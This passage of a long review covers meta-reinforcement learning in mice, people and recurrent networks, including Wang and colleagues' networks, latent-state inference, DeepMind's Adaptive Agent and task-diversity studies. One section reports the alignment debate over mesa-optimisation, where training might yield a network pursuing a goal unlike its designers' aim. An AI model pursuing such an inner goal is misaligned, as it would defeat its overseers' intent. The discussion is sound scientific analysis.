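| Change in an odour's meaning | Inexperienced mice | Mice experienced with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| From no water to water | 80.5 trials | 2.4 trials |
| From water to no water | 52.3 trials | 8.1 trials |

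The first row overstates the benefit of practice with reversals. The figure of 80.5 comes from mice learning what an odour meant for the first time, whereas the experienced mice were relearning an odour they knew well. The second row is a fairer comparison because the inexperienced mice were going through their first reversal, and it shows a gain of between six- and sevenfold rather than more than thirtyfold. Some of the experienced mice's advantage may also have come from having spent many more days in the apparatus.

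In a further test, Lee and colleagues presented only one of the odours for up to 20 trials after a reversal, then brought back the other. The experienced mice had already changed their response to the returning odour, even though they had not smelled it since the reversal, while mice in their first reversal had not. Faster learning of a separate value for each odour cannot explain this result, because an outcome after one odour would change only that odour's value. The experienced mice seem to have worked out which of two familiar arrangements was in force, which is called latent-state inference.

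Their inferences depended on the pattern they had learned. For another group of mice, the two odours always started or stopped bringing water together. When one odour stopped bringing water, these mice also licked less for the other, while mice that had learned that the odours had opposite meanings licked more for it. Mice for which the odours changed independently made little or no inference.

The fast updating came with poor memory. Mice in the stable task still told the odours apart on the first trial after an eight-day break. Mice in the reversing task licked for both odours after one day, or even after a five-minute pause within a session. In a version with three odours, the same animals forgot only the one whose meaning changed. Forgetting may not fully explain these results, because a mouse that has learned to expect reversals might reasonably become less sure of the current arrangement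 as time passes, although the odours never swapped between sessions.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the slow learning depended on changes in the connections between brain cells, and that the fast updating depended on ongoing activity. To test this, they injected the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps animals associate cues with rewards, with a drug that interferes with such changes. The drug made mice worse at learning the stable task on their first day but had no detectable effect on mice experienced with reversals. Switching the region's cells off with light while an odour was present impaired performance in both tasks, so the experienced mice still needed the amygdala, but apparently not new changes in its connections. Switching the cells off just before the odour arrived disrupted only the reversing task, which would make sense if their activity carried information about which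 arrangement was in force. The drug acted on only one region, so changes in connections elsewhere could still have contributed.

Recurrent networks with 20 units made the same transition. They learned to predict reward from a series of odours and outcomes, and unlike the bandit network of Wang and colleagues, they kept adjusting their weights throughout. At first they updated their predictions slowly after each reversal, but over 18 blocks of 50 trials they became much faster, abruptly so in some networks. Lee and colleagues then froze the weights. New networks could no longer learn the stable task, but those experienced with reversals could still follow each swap. Their activity between trials now showed which block they were in. This activity drifted during a long pause, so they too became forgetful.

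The transition depended on how many past trials the learning rule used to adjust the weights. Networks developed fast updating when they learned from about the last 50 trials, but not when they learned from roughly the last 12. Lee and colleagues also left out networks that never learned the reversing task well, so their results show how successful networks solved it, not how often training succeeds.

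### Practised planning in people

Practice can also make planning take less effort. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (2015), Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had people play the two-step task for three days. In some blocks, people had to remember two digits while making their choices, then say at the end of each trial which had been larger in size or in value. The researchers estimated how far each person's choices followed a model of the task, from 0 (entirely model-free) to 1 (entirely model-based).

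On the first day, remembering the digits lowered this score by an average of 0.12 among 22 people. A separate group of 23 practised the two-step task alone for two days and met the digits only on the third. Remembering them made no detectable difference to this group's score. The group answered 83% of the questions about the digits correctly, close to the other group's 82% on its first day, so they had not simply ignored them. Among people who had the digits every day, the score while remembering digits rose by 0.32 from the first day to the third, compared with 0.11 without the digits. Part of that improvement may have come from practice with the digits themselves. The results describe only people who could do both tasks at once, since Economides and colleagues excluded 16 others for poor accuracy on the digits.

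It is less certain that the trained participants were still planning. Economides and colleagues suggest that the calculation may have become more efficient or moved to other parts of the brain. Participants might also have worked out the value of their next choice at the end of each trial and stored the answer, or found a shortcut that gives nearly the same choices as a full model. Someone who relied on a stored answer could still fail a devaluation test.

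Economides and colleagues attribute the difference from the rat experiments on habit to what people practised. Those rats repeated one action for one reward, but in the two-step task the chance of winning with each option kept drifting, so no single choice stayed best for long. Only the links between first choices and second stages stayed the same, and people got better at using those links. The same explanation fits Harlow's monkeys and the mice experienced with reversals. It fits the overlearning reversal effect less well, because overtrained rats repeat a single choice and may still reverse it faster.

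However, none of these experiments devalued the food, water or money used as rewards, and the animals and people could usually learn from the outcomes of their new choices. The studies therefore don't show that overtraining one action makes an animal or person respond more to devaluation. The closest evidence is still the experiment in which people worked for gold bars and diamonds.

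## A recurrent network trained by reward that behaves as if it plans

Monkeys that practised many object problems, and mice that practised reversals, became faster at dealing with the next one. The bandit network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 improved in a similar way, and it is the founding case for the idea that long reward training can make an artificial agent more adaptable. In a more surprising result from the same paper, a network trained with a purely model-free algorithm made choices that psychologists usually treat as a sign of planning. The network might have been working out the consequences of its actions, or it might have been recognising one of two familiar situations and giving a stored response, which would make it more habitual than its choices suggest.

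### Slow training and fast learning

The network has 48 units for the simpler tasks. It receives its last action and reward, and an observation of its current situation if the task has one. It produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. During training, a model-free algorithm, meaning one with no model of which actions lead where, compares this estimate with the reward the network collects. It then adjusts the weights to make the actions just taken more likely if the reward was higher than the estimate, and less likely if it was lower.

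Training consists of thousands of episodes, each with a new task from the same family. The researchers reset the network's activity at the start of each episode, so only the weights carry over. Because the best action changes between episodes, training tends to produce weights that let the network's activity store useful information about the current episode. As in the bandit experiment, the researchers freeze the weights before the test.

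The fast learning within an episode can be very different from the slow training that produced it. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that brains work the same way, with the chemical messenger dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly by itself. One of their simulations used a two-armed bandit whose odds stayed the same for 100 trials and swapped every 25 trials for another 100. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted faster while the odds were swapping, as people do in this task. The learning rates that best described its choices were orders of magnitude higher than 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights.

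The networks also learned how to explore. In a bandit with eleven arms, Wang and colleagues put a payoff of 5 on one of the first ten arms and a payoff of 1 on the other nine. The eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but the size of its payment showed where the 5 was. Each episode lasted five trials. An agent that tries the first ten arms in turn until it finds the 5 earns 11 on average. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm gives up some reward on the first trial but earns about 20.5 overall. The trained network used this second strategy. Because the eleventh arm was the informative one in every episode, the weights could have stored "start with the eleventh arm" as a fixed opening move, even though the behaviour looks like foresight.

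What the networks learned also depended on regularities in their training tasks. In some bandit tasks, the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a win on one arm was also evidence against the other. Networks trained on these linked arms did better on linked arms than networks trained on unrelated arms, but did worse on unrelated arms.

### The two-step task with numbers

In Wang and colleagues' version of the two-step task, the agent first chooses between two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Action *a*₁ leads to state S₂ with probability 0.75 and to state S₃ with probability 0.25, and *a*₂ reverses these probabilities. One of the two states gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The transition probabilities stay fixed throughout training and testing. The state more likely to give a reward varies at random between episodes, and the network has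 ten trials in each episode to learn which one it is.

Suppose the agent starts an episode with *a*₂, reaches S₂ by the rare route and gets a reward. Beforehand, S₂ and S₃ were equally likely to be the good state. A reward at S₂ is nine times as likely if S₂ is the good state, so the probability that it is rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A planner would use this to work out what each state and each action is worth:

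- S₂: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- S₃: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
- *a*₁: 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66
- *a*₂: 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.34

The planner therefore switches to *a*₁, although *a*₂ has just led to a reward. An agent that stores one value for each action would instead favour *a*₂ again. If both values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the reward raises the value of *a*₂ to 0.55 and leaves the value of *a*₁ at 0.5.

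The two agents also disagree if the rare route ends without a reward. S₃ is now probably the good state, so the planner repeats *a*₂, while the other agent's stored value for *a*₂ falls to 0.45, making it more likely to switch. After a common route, both agents repeat a rewarded choice and change an unrewarded one. Researchers can therefore look for planning by counting how often an agent repeats its first choice after each of the four combinations of route and outcome.

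The network's choices followed the planner's pattern in all four cases. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from its input, its performance fell to chance. Wang and Kurth-Nelson repeated the experiment with more reliable routes (0.8 and 0.2) and longer episodes of 100 trials, in which the good and bad states had a 2.5% chance of swapping on every trial. They trained eight networks from different random starting points for 10,000 episodes, then tested them with frozen weights on 300 more. All eight behaved like planners, as rats had in an earlier experiment with the same design.

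Training can favour planning only if planning earns more reward, and it hardly does in the version of the task that most people have played. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents that combined planning and stored values in different proportions, and found that the amount of planning made no difference to how much reward the agents earned. In that version, the common route occurs only 70% of the time and the chances of reward drift between 0.25 and 0.75, so a better first choice often gains very little. Wang and colleagues made the difference in the chance of reward between the two states much larger so that planning would earn more.

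### Harlow's task on a simulated screen

In the network version of Harlow's experiment, the network had to turn its view towards a cross in the middle of a simulated screen, then towards a photograph on the left or right. One photograph brought a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. Each episode used the same pair for up to ten trials in the 2016 experiment and six in the 2018 one, but the photographs changed sides at random. Position therefore did not predict reward, and the network had to remember a photograph and whether it brought a reward. For the test, the researchers froze the weights and used photographs that had never appeared in training.

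By the end of training, the successful networks guessed on the first trial and almost always chose correctly from the second trial onwards. Early in training, accuracy rose only gradually over an episode. Wang and Kurth-Nelson plotted accuracy on each of the six trials at seven successive stages of training, and the curves closely resembled those of Harlow's monkeys. The results were the same when the unrewarded photograph was new on every trial, so the networks did not need to see the same pair each time.

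But most networks never reached this level. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and 14 (28%) achieved the maximum score. The curves show only those 14. In the 2016 experiment, 26% of networks with one recurrent layer succeeded, compared with 43% of those with two.

Even the successful networks needed very different amounts of training. Each learned from 32 copies of the task running in parallel. They typically needed about 3,400 episodes per copy to learn to steer and look, and about 4,900 more to improve from above chance to maximum performance. The slowest network needed more than 82,000 for that second stage. Harlow's monkeys had 344 problems, although they already knew how to look at objects and pick them up. Long training on changing problems enabled some networks to learn from a single trial, but it didn't reliably produce this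 ability.

### Stored responses that look like plans

The main objection to calling this planning is that several kinds of agent can produce the planner's pattern in the two-step task without looking ahead. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed this with simulations before the network existed.

Even an agent with ordinary stored values can seem to plan when the task has reliable routes and a clear difference between the states. Such an agent usually prefers its choice more strongly when that choice is right. Right choices also lead more often than wrong ones do to a reward by the common route, or to no reward by the rare one. The agent tends to repeat its choice after these outcomes, as a planner would, because it already preferred that choice. Researchers can correct for this by also measuring how often an agent repeats correct choices in general.

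Two other agents pass even the corrected test. One, which Akam and colleagues call reward-as-cue, remembers only where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. It uses model-free learning to learn a response to each of the four possible combinations, such as "after a reward in S₂, choose *a*₁". Its choices depend only on the most recent trial, so an analysis of earlier trials can detect it.

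The other agent uses latent-state inference and is much harder to tell from a planner. In the example above, it too would raise the probability that S₂ is the good state from 0.5 to 0.9. It would then follow a stored rule to choose *a*₁ when S₂ is probably good, without ever calculating that *a*₁ is worth 0.66 and *a*₂ 0.34. This task has only two hidden situations, so two stored responses are enough to make the planner's choice. In the simulations this agent earned about as much reward as the planner. Akam and colleagues could separate the two by fitting models to their choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, far more data than most experiments collect.

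Changing the task to make planning worthwhile also makes this shortcut easier to learn. In simulations of the original task, the planner and the agent with ordinary stored values each earned a reward on about 56% of trials. In a simplified version with more reliable routes and more distinct states, the planner earned a reward on 65% of trials and the other agent on 59%. But in this version the location of a reward also predicts the best first choice more reliably, so an agent gains more by storing a response to it.

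Akam and colleagues expected animals to find the shortcut only after long experience, because they must see the good state change several times to notice the regularity. People in most two-step experiments play about 200 trials and hear the rules beforehand, so they are less likely to find it. Akam and colleagues thought the shortcut might explain why practised participants in a study by Economides and colleagues could remember digits without seeming to plan less. A network that plays 10,000 episodes of 100 trials has a million trials to learn the same regularity.

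Wang and colleagues knew of the critique and wrote that they suspected their network worked this way. The later experiments don't rule it out. Rewards from several trials back still influenced the 2018 networks' choices. This counts against the reward-as-cue agent but not against the latent-state agent, which is also influenced by those earlier rewards. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also examined one network's prediction errors, meaning the gaps between the reward it expected and what followed. These closely matched the errors of a planning algorithm and were unrelated to anything distinctive in the errors of a model-free one. But their planning algorithm itself inferred which of the two states was currently good, so we would expect a close match from latent-state inference as well as from planning.

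Ji-An and Mattar's (2022) conference poster, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, provides more direct evidence. They trained recurrent networks on the two-step task and fitted four families of models to the networks' choices: ordinary model-free, reward-as-cue, planning and latent-state. The planning and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model predicted trial-by-trial probabilities consistent with the networks' own. With longer training, the networks' activity matched the latent-state pattern more closely.

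In this case more training seems to have made the networks rely more on stored responses, as overtraining is supposed to do in rats. But an agent with stored responses to two hidden situations can still change its choice after a single surprising reward. Akam and colleagues describe such strategies as more sophisticated than ordinary habits, because the agent responds to what it infers about its situation, which need not be directly visible. The networks could therefore become more habitual in how they chose and still adapt quickly when the good state changed.

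This conclusion depends on which models Ji-An and Mattar compared, and the best of the four families may still describe the network poorly. The same laboratory later found this problem with models of animal behavior. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks of one to four units to predict the choices of monkeys, rats and mice in reversal and two-step tasks. The networks predicted these choices more accurately than over 30 standard models, including models of planning and of latent-state inference, so the animals seem to follow neither strategy exactly.

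### Swapping the routes

Akam and colleagues proposed distinguishing a planner from an agent with stored responses by reversing the routes as well as the rewards. Suppose *a*₁ now usually leads to S₃, and *a*₂ to S₂, while S₂ remains the good state. The latent-state agent keeps finding rewards in S₂, correctly infers that S₂ is good, and chooses *a*₁ as before. Its probability of reward is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random and 0.70 for choosing *a*₂. A planner that keeps learning where its actions lead would switch to *a*₂.

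The table shows how different agents respond to the two kinds of change when none has seen the routes swapped before and those that rely on stored responses cannot revise them.

| Agent | Good and bad states swap | Routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| One stored value per action | Adapts slowly | Adapts slowly |
| Stored response to each hidden situation | Adapts quickly | Keeps making the wrong choice |
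| Planner with a fixed model of the routes | Adapts quickly | Keeps making the wrong choice |
| Planner that keeps learning the routes | Adapts quickly | Adapts as it learns the new routes |

The simplest agent eventually adapts to both a change in rewards and a swap of routes, because its stored values follow the rewards, whatever caused them to change. The latent-state agent adapts faster to a change in rewards but can't adapt to a swap of routes. An agent that fails after a swap may still have been planning, since a planner that treats the routes as permanent would also fail. Success is more informative, but only if the swap is new to the agent. If training included swaps, there would be four hidden situations, and a network could learn a response to each. Akam and colleagues note that inference would then be considerably more complicated, but a network might manage it with enough training.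 Wang and colleagues kept the routes fixed in both the 2016 and the 2018 experiments, so their results don't show how the networks would have responded to a swap.

This one change had a large effect in experiments on mice. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) trained 17 mice on a two-step task in which both the rewards and the routes reversed from time to time. The mice adjusted to both kinds of reversal, somewhat faster for routes (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than for rewards (22.7 trials). The model that best described their behavior combined planning, stored values, forgetting and a tendency to repeat old choices. Mice trained with fixed routes behaved very differently, which suggests they had learned a different strategy.

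Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, studied that strategy in 18 highly trained mice. The routes were fixed, and the mice's choices fitted planning and latent-state inference about equally well. Dopamine activity distinguished the two more clearly. After a reward in one state, the dopamine response to reaching the other state on the next trial was lower. This makes sense if the mice inferred that a reward in one state meant a worse chance in the other, but not if they learned the value of each state separately, as a standard planner does. Artificially raising or lowering dopamine activity when the outcome arrived did not affect the next choice. The mice seem to have used the reward as evidence of which situation they were in, so it could change their choices without having to strengthen the preceding action.

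### Keeping track of the current task

Latent-state inference may explain much more of these networks' behavior than what they do on the two-step task. An agent in a meta-RL experiment receives observations and rewards but isn't told which task it has been given. The best it can do is keep a probability for each possible task, update those probabilities as evidence comes in, and act on them. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) built this idea into their agent by adding a second network. They used information that the agent did not receive to train this network to identify the current task.

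Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argued that an ordinary recurrent network already learns to do this in its activity. They tested this idea by comparing two agents. One kept its activity from one attempt at a task to the next. The other had its activity reset after every attempt, but its input identified the task from the second attempt onwards. If the two behaved alike, knowing the task would be enough to explain what the first agent gained from its memory.

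The two agents did behave alike. In a bandit where one arm always paid 1 and the other never paid, both guessed on the first of ten pulls and then chose correctly, earning an average total of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched for the goal on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second. These results fit the belief-state account but test it only weakly, because each experiment had only two tasks and a single attempt was enough to identify the current one with certainty. The experiments don't show whether networks revise their beliefs correctly when evidence is weak or there are many possible tasks.

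The account would explain a failure that other researchers had reported. A recurrent agent that had learned to walk a simulated ant robot forwards could not make it walk backwards. Alver and Precup consider this unsurprising, because walking backwards was not among the tasks the agent had learned to recognise. Fast adaptation of this kind may extend only to tasks that resemble those in training.

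Alver and Precup also thought it unsurprising that Wang and colleagues' network looked like a planner, since an agent needs a model of how each task works to revise its beliefs about which task it faces. That is true in general, but the two-step task requires very little of such a model. The agent can see which state it has reached, and the routes are the same in every episode, so the route it took is no evidence of which state is good. To revise its belief, the agent needs to know only the chance of reward in each state. It needs to know the routes only to choose an action, and a stored response can replace that knowledge.

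### The debate over emergence

Wang and Kurth-Nelson named three conditions that together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm: a recurrent network that receives its past actions and rewards, model-free training of its weights, and a series of related tasks. The researchers had not designed the second algorithm, and Matthew Botvinick, a senior author of both papers, later described it as emerging out of nowhere.

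His description started an argument among people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their designers' aims. Some took it as evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely and hard to prevent. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the goal that guided the training. They thought that if a small network could develop its own learning algorithm without anyone intending it, larger ones might develop their own searches and goals.

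Critics replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement-learning theory and should surprise only people who did not know that theory. When an agent cannot see everything that matters, its best action depends on what has happened so far. In a new bandit game, any good agent has to try the arms and then favour the one that gives more reward, and an observer will call this learning whether or not the weights change. The critics accepted that the network could be described as running a second learning algorithm, but thought "acting on past observations" described it equally well.

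They also objected that the behaviour is weak evidence of what happens inside the network. A rule such as "choose the picture that was rewarded recently" solves Harlow's task without comparing possible plans or pursuing a goal. Defenders of the result answered that the networks do more than repeat the last rewarded choice. In bandits they weigh uncertain evidence over many trials and come close to the theoretically best performance. But this is evidence that the networks infer the odds of reward well, which an agent can do without searching through possible actions and their consequences.

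The critics are right that theory predicts how the best agent would behave. But theory doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent, and 36 of the 50 networks in the Harlow experiment fell short of it. The experiments therefore add to the theory by showing that ordinary model-free training can sometimes produce one. They offer little support for the stronger claim that the networks carry out an inner search, especially since Ji-An and Mattar's results suggest that the networks relied on stored responses in the task where their behavior looked most like planning.

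Later researchers have built networks in which looking ahead is easier to identify. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a meta-RL network that uses a learned model of its surroundings to imagine experiences, which alter the network's activity and thereby its choices. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, the agent can take "mental" actions, such as simulating a future action, as well as physical ones. Each mental action slightly reduces the agent's reward and returns information as the network's next input, so researchers can see when the agent looks ahead and what it learns. In both cases, though, the designers built in the means to simulate.

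Planning might still emerge without such help if the tasks varied too much for stored responses to cover them. A network can handle a task with two hidden situations by storing two responses, but a short list of responses would not cover a new maze every time. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work by Ilin and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a method that calculates each position's value from the positions it leads to.

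## Training on very many tasks, and how varied they must be

Wang and colleagues trained small networks, each on a single narrow family of tasks. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind used the same approach to train a network with more than 350 million weights on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learned to solve unfamiliar problems in a simulated 3D world about as fast as people do. Experiments with much simpler tasks help explain why the variety of its training mattered.

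### The Adaptive Agent

AdA trained in a program called XLand 2.0, which generates landscapes, objects and games. Each game has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules that replace some objects with others. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The game can hide some or all of its rules from the agent, and some rules destroy objects the agent needs. In one test task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the ingredients, so the agent has to experiment.

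A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it discovered in earlier trials. During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task. Its memory was a transformer with access to the previous 1,800 time steps, enough for six of the longest trials. Bauer and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in this world. They recovered most of the transformer's performance by adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network retrieve its earlier activity.

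Wang and colleagues used a purely model-free training algorithm. AdA's algorithm also taught the network to predict rewards and its own actions up to four steps ahead, and used a learned model to calculate the network's training targets. Any signs of planning would therefore be less surprising in AdA than in the earlier networks.

Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn much from. The researchers therefore trained it on an archive of 1,000 tasks where its estimates of future reward were still poor in the final trial. They replaced these tasks as AdA improved, and the tasks became more complex as training went on. Agents trained this way, or with a simpler filter for difficulty, did much better than agents trained on random tasks.

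AdA trained for 100 billion time steps. Each trial takes at least 75 steps, so it completed at most 1.3 billion trials. It stayed on each task for about 30 trials at a time, so it trained on at most about 44 million tasks, or 0.2% of the pool. This training is very different from overtraining in animals.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with its weights fixed. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of them. The researchers also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 others. On most of these 30 tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial at least as steeply as the people did. The people reported a delay in the controls, which may have lowered their scores but is less likely to explain how quickly they improved.

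People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player had to use a third object to push two others together, because either of the two was destroyed if the player touched it. Using an object as a tool is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had had little chance to learn it. AdA also scored the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight. Unlike the network in the eleven-armed bandit, it apparently did not give up early reward to gather information for later. Bauer and colleagues think this may be either the best strategy in XLand or a weakness of their training.

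### Which kinds of scale helped

Bauer and colleagues varied several features of the training separately. The table shows how long the agents in each comparison trained and what happened.

| Feature | Values compared | Training steps | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the transformer | 6 to 265 million weights | 75 billion | Larger networks scored higher, especially when they had more trials |
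| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | 25 billion | Longer memories scored higher, especially with more trials |
| Number of tasks in the pool | 200 million or 25 billion | 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, with a bigger gain for the larger network |
| Variety of landscapes | One empty room or 4,000 landscapes | 23 billion | Networks above 42 million weights got worse in the empty room but better with varied landscapes |
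| Most trials per task in training | 6 or 24 | 50 billion | Agents trained with up to 24 trials kept improving for longer |

The empty room had 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects, so the two sets of landscapes contained about the same number of tasks. The benefit of a larger network therefore seems to depend on how much the tasks differ as well as how many there are. But the agents in the two settings had also imitated different earlier agents at the start of training, which may account for some of the difference in benefit.

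Larger networks also need more computation for each step. When Bauer and colleagues gave every network the same total computation, the best had about 57 million weights in its transformer. The largest could train for only 5 billion steps, compared with 97 billion for the smallest. When they counted only the computation spent on learning, and not on acting, larger networks still did better.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training length. AdA was still improving after 100 billion steps, but the experiments don't show whether longer training would eventually make it worse. One result suggests a drawback to training the same network for a long time. The researchers had a new, identical network imitate an agent that had trained for 25 billion steps, then continued training the new network as usual. It did much better than the old one, even when they counted the old network's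 experience as part of the new one's total. They suspect that what the old network had learned early on was holding it back, as in the agents that Nikishin and colleagues studied.

### When adapting is worth learning

Training on many tasks doesn't always produce an agent that adapts. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) showed that the same training method can produce either a learning strategy or a fixed response, depending on the tasks.

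The task is a two-armed bandit. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm's average reward, μ, is fixed within an episode, called a lifetime, but changes between lifetimes. It is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σₚ, so the risky arm is usually worse. Individual rewards vary around μ with a standard deviation of σₗ. Lifetimes differ a great deal when σₚ is large, and the agent needs many pulls to tell which kind of lifetime it is in when σₗ is large.

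Suppose the agent has *T* pulls and tries the risky arm *n* times before settling on whichever arm seems better. Its expected total reward is

*R*(*n*) = −*n* + (*T* − *n*) × *G*(*n*)

The first term is the expected loss from trying the risky arm, which averages 1 per pull. *G*(*n*) is the average reward per later pull across all lifetimes, counting 0 for those in which the agent returns to the safe arm. More tries increase *G*(*n*) because the agent chooses more accurately, but they leave fewer pulls in which to benefit. The table applies this formula to five invented cases.

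| Variation between lifetimes (σₚ) | Variation between payments (σₗ) | Lifetime in pulls (*T*) | Best number of tries | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | About 90 | 81 |

When σₚ is 0.5, the risky arm is better in only about 2% of lifetimes. If payments don't vary, one pull reveals the arm's value, but trying it lowers the expected total payment unless the lifetime is at least 237 pulls. When σₚ is 2, the risky arm is better in 31% of lifetimes, so knowing which arm to choose would be very useful. But if payments vary widely, an agent with 100 pulls can't find out soon enough to benefit, so its best strategy is never to try the risky arm. A fixed response can therefore be best even when the right action often differs between lifetimes.

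Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks with 48 units on many combinations of σₚ and σₗ, for 30,000 lifetimes each. The networks behaved much as the formula predicts. They tried the risky arm and then chose between the two for combinations on one side of a sharp boundary, and always chose the safe arm on the other side, even in lifetimes when the risky one was better. Longer lifetimes moved the boundary so that learning became worthwhile in more of the tasks.

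Close to the boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points on a task where learning was slightly better in theory. Some never tried the risky arm, while others explored and learned, so two agents trained the same way can differ in whether they adapt at all. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

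Repetition did not cause the fixed choice, although that choice looks like a habit. Networks with the same lifetime had the same amount of training, whether or not they ended up adapting, but they differed in how much they could gain by adapting. Lange and Sprekeler did not vary the number of training lifetimes, so their results don't show whether longer training would turn a learning strategy into a fixed one.

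Lange and Sprekeler found a similar pattern in a six-by-six maze with three rewards. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of 5 places, and a large one in any of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes always walked to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Once these last agents had found the large reward, they took a shorter route to it, but near the end of a lifetime they went to the small reward if the large one was too far away. Lange and Sprekeler consider this a clear sign of model-based behaviour, but a learned response to the agent's position and the time remaining might produce the same choices.

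Agents trained on one lifetime length also did worse when their lifetime in the test was longer or shorter. Similarly, when AdA trained with up to six trials per task, it stopped improving after 13 trials in the test.

### How many tasks are enough

The AdA experiments don't show how many tasks an agent needs before it can solve new ones, because even their smaller pool had 200 million. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for this threshold in transformers that learned to predict numbers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. To produce a target, the researchers multiplied each number in the list by the matching number in an input, added the results, and then added random noise. The transformer saw up to 16 inputs from the same task, one at a time, and predicted the target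 for each from the earlier examples.

Two methods do this well. The first, based on memory, compares the examples with every list from training and weights each list in proportion to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the sum of the list's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. This is latent-state inference with one hidden state per training task. The second, ridge regression, estimates the list directly from the examples, so it also works for lists that never appeared in training.

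A simpler task with one hidden multiplier shows the difference. Suppose each training task multiplied the input by either 1 or 4, and a new task multiplies by 2. In the new task's examples, an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4. With a σ² of 0.25, the method based on memory assigns almost all the probability to a multiplier of 1, because 4 fits the examples much worse, so it predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier at 1.90 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

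Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers closely matched the performance of the memory-based method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they solved new tasks about as well as the best possible method.

More training had opposite effects below and above this threshold. Without adding tasks, the researchers either doubled the number of training steps from 500,000 to a million or increased the number of examples in each step. Below the threshold, the extra training made the transformer rely more on remembered tasks and perform worse on new ones. Above it, the extra training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same for both ways of adding training.

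They trained a smaller transformer for up to 2 million steps. Its threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and did not change when training was four times as long. Below the threshold, the network at first became more like ridge regression and then moved away from it. This reversal came later with more tasks. Up to about a thousand tasks, quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before the reversal began. In this range, a network can become better at new tasks and then lose that ability if it continues training on the same training tasks.

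Networks above the threshold kept improving at new tasks, which is surprising because relying on remembered tasks would have given them a lower error in training. To test whether they simply couldn't store so many tasks precisely, Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a version of the memory method that blurred the remembered tasks by the best possible amount. The transformer still did better on new tasks. They suggest that something in ordinary training favours the general solution, but they did not identify it.

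Wurgaft and colleagues found that adding tasks had the same effect in linear regression as with urns. Longer training partly reversed that effect in their work, so the networks of Raventós and colleagues might also return to remembered tasks above the threshold if they trained for long enough, although they showed no sign of this after 2 million steps.

Larger networks may need more variety. When Raventós and colleagues made their small transformer wider or deeper, its threshold rose, but widening their main transformer made no difference. The rise fits the finding that a larger AdA gained more from a larger pool of tasks. Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of the hidden lists, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled. The range of possible lists grows much faster, so a transformer can learn a general method without seeing most of the possible tasks.

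### How different the tasks must be

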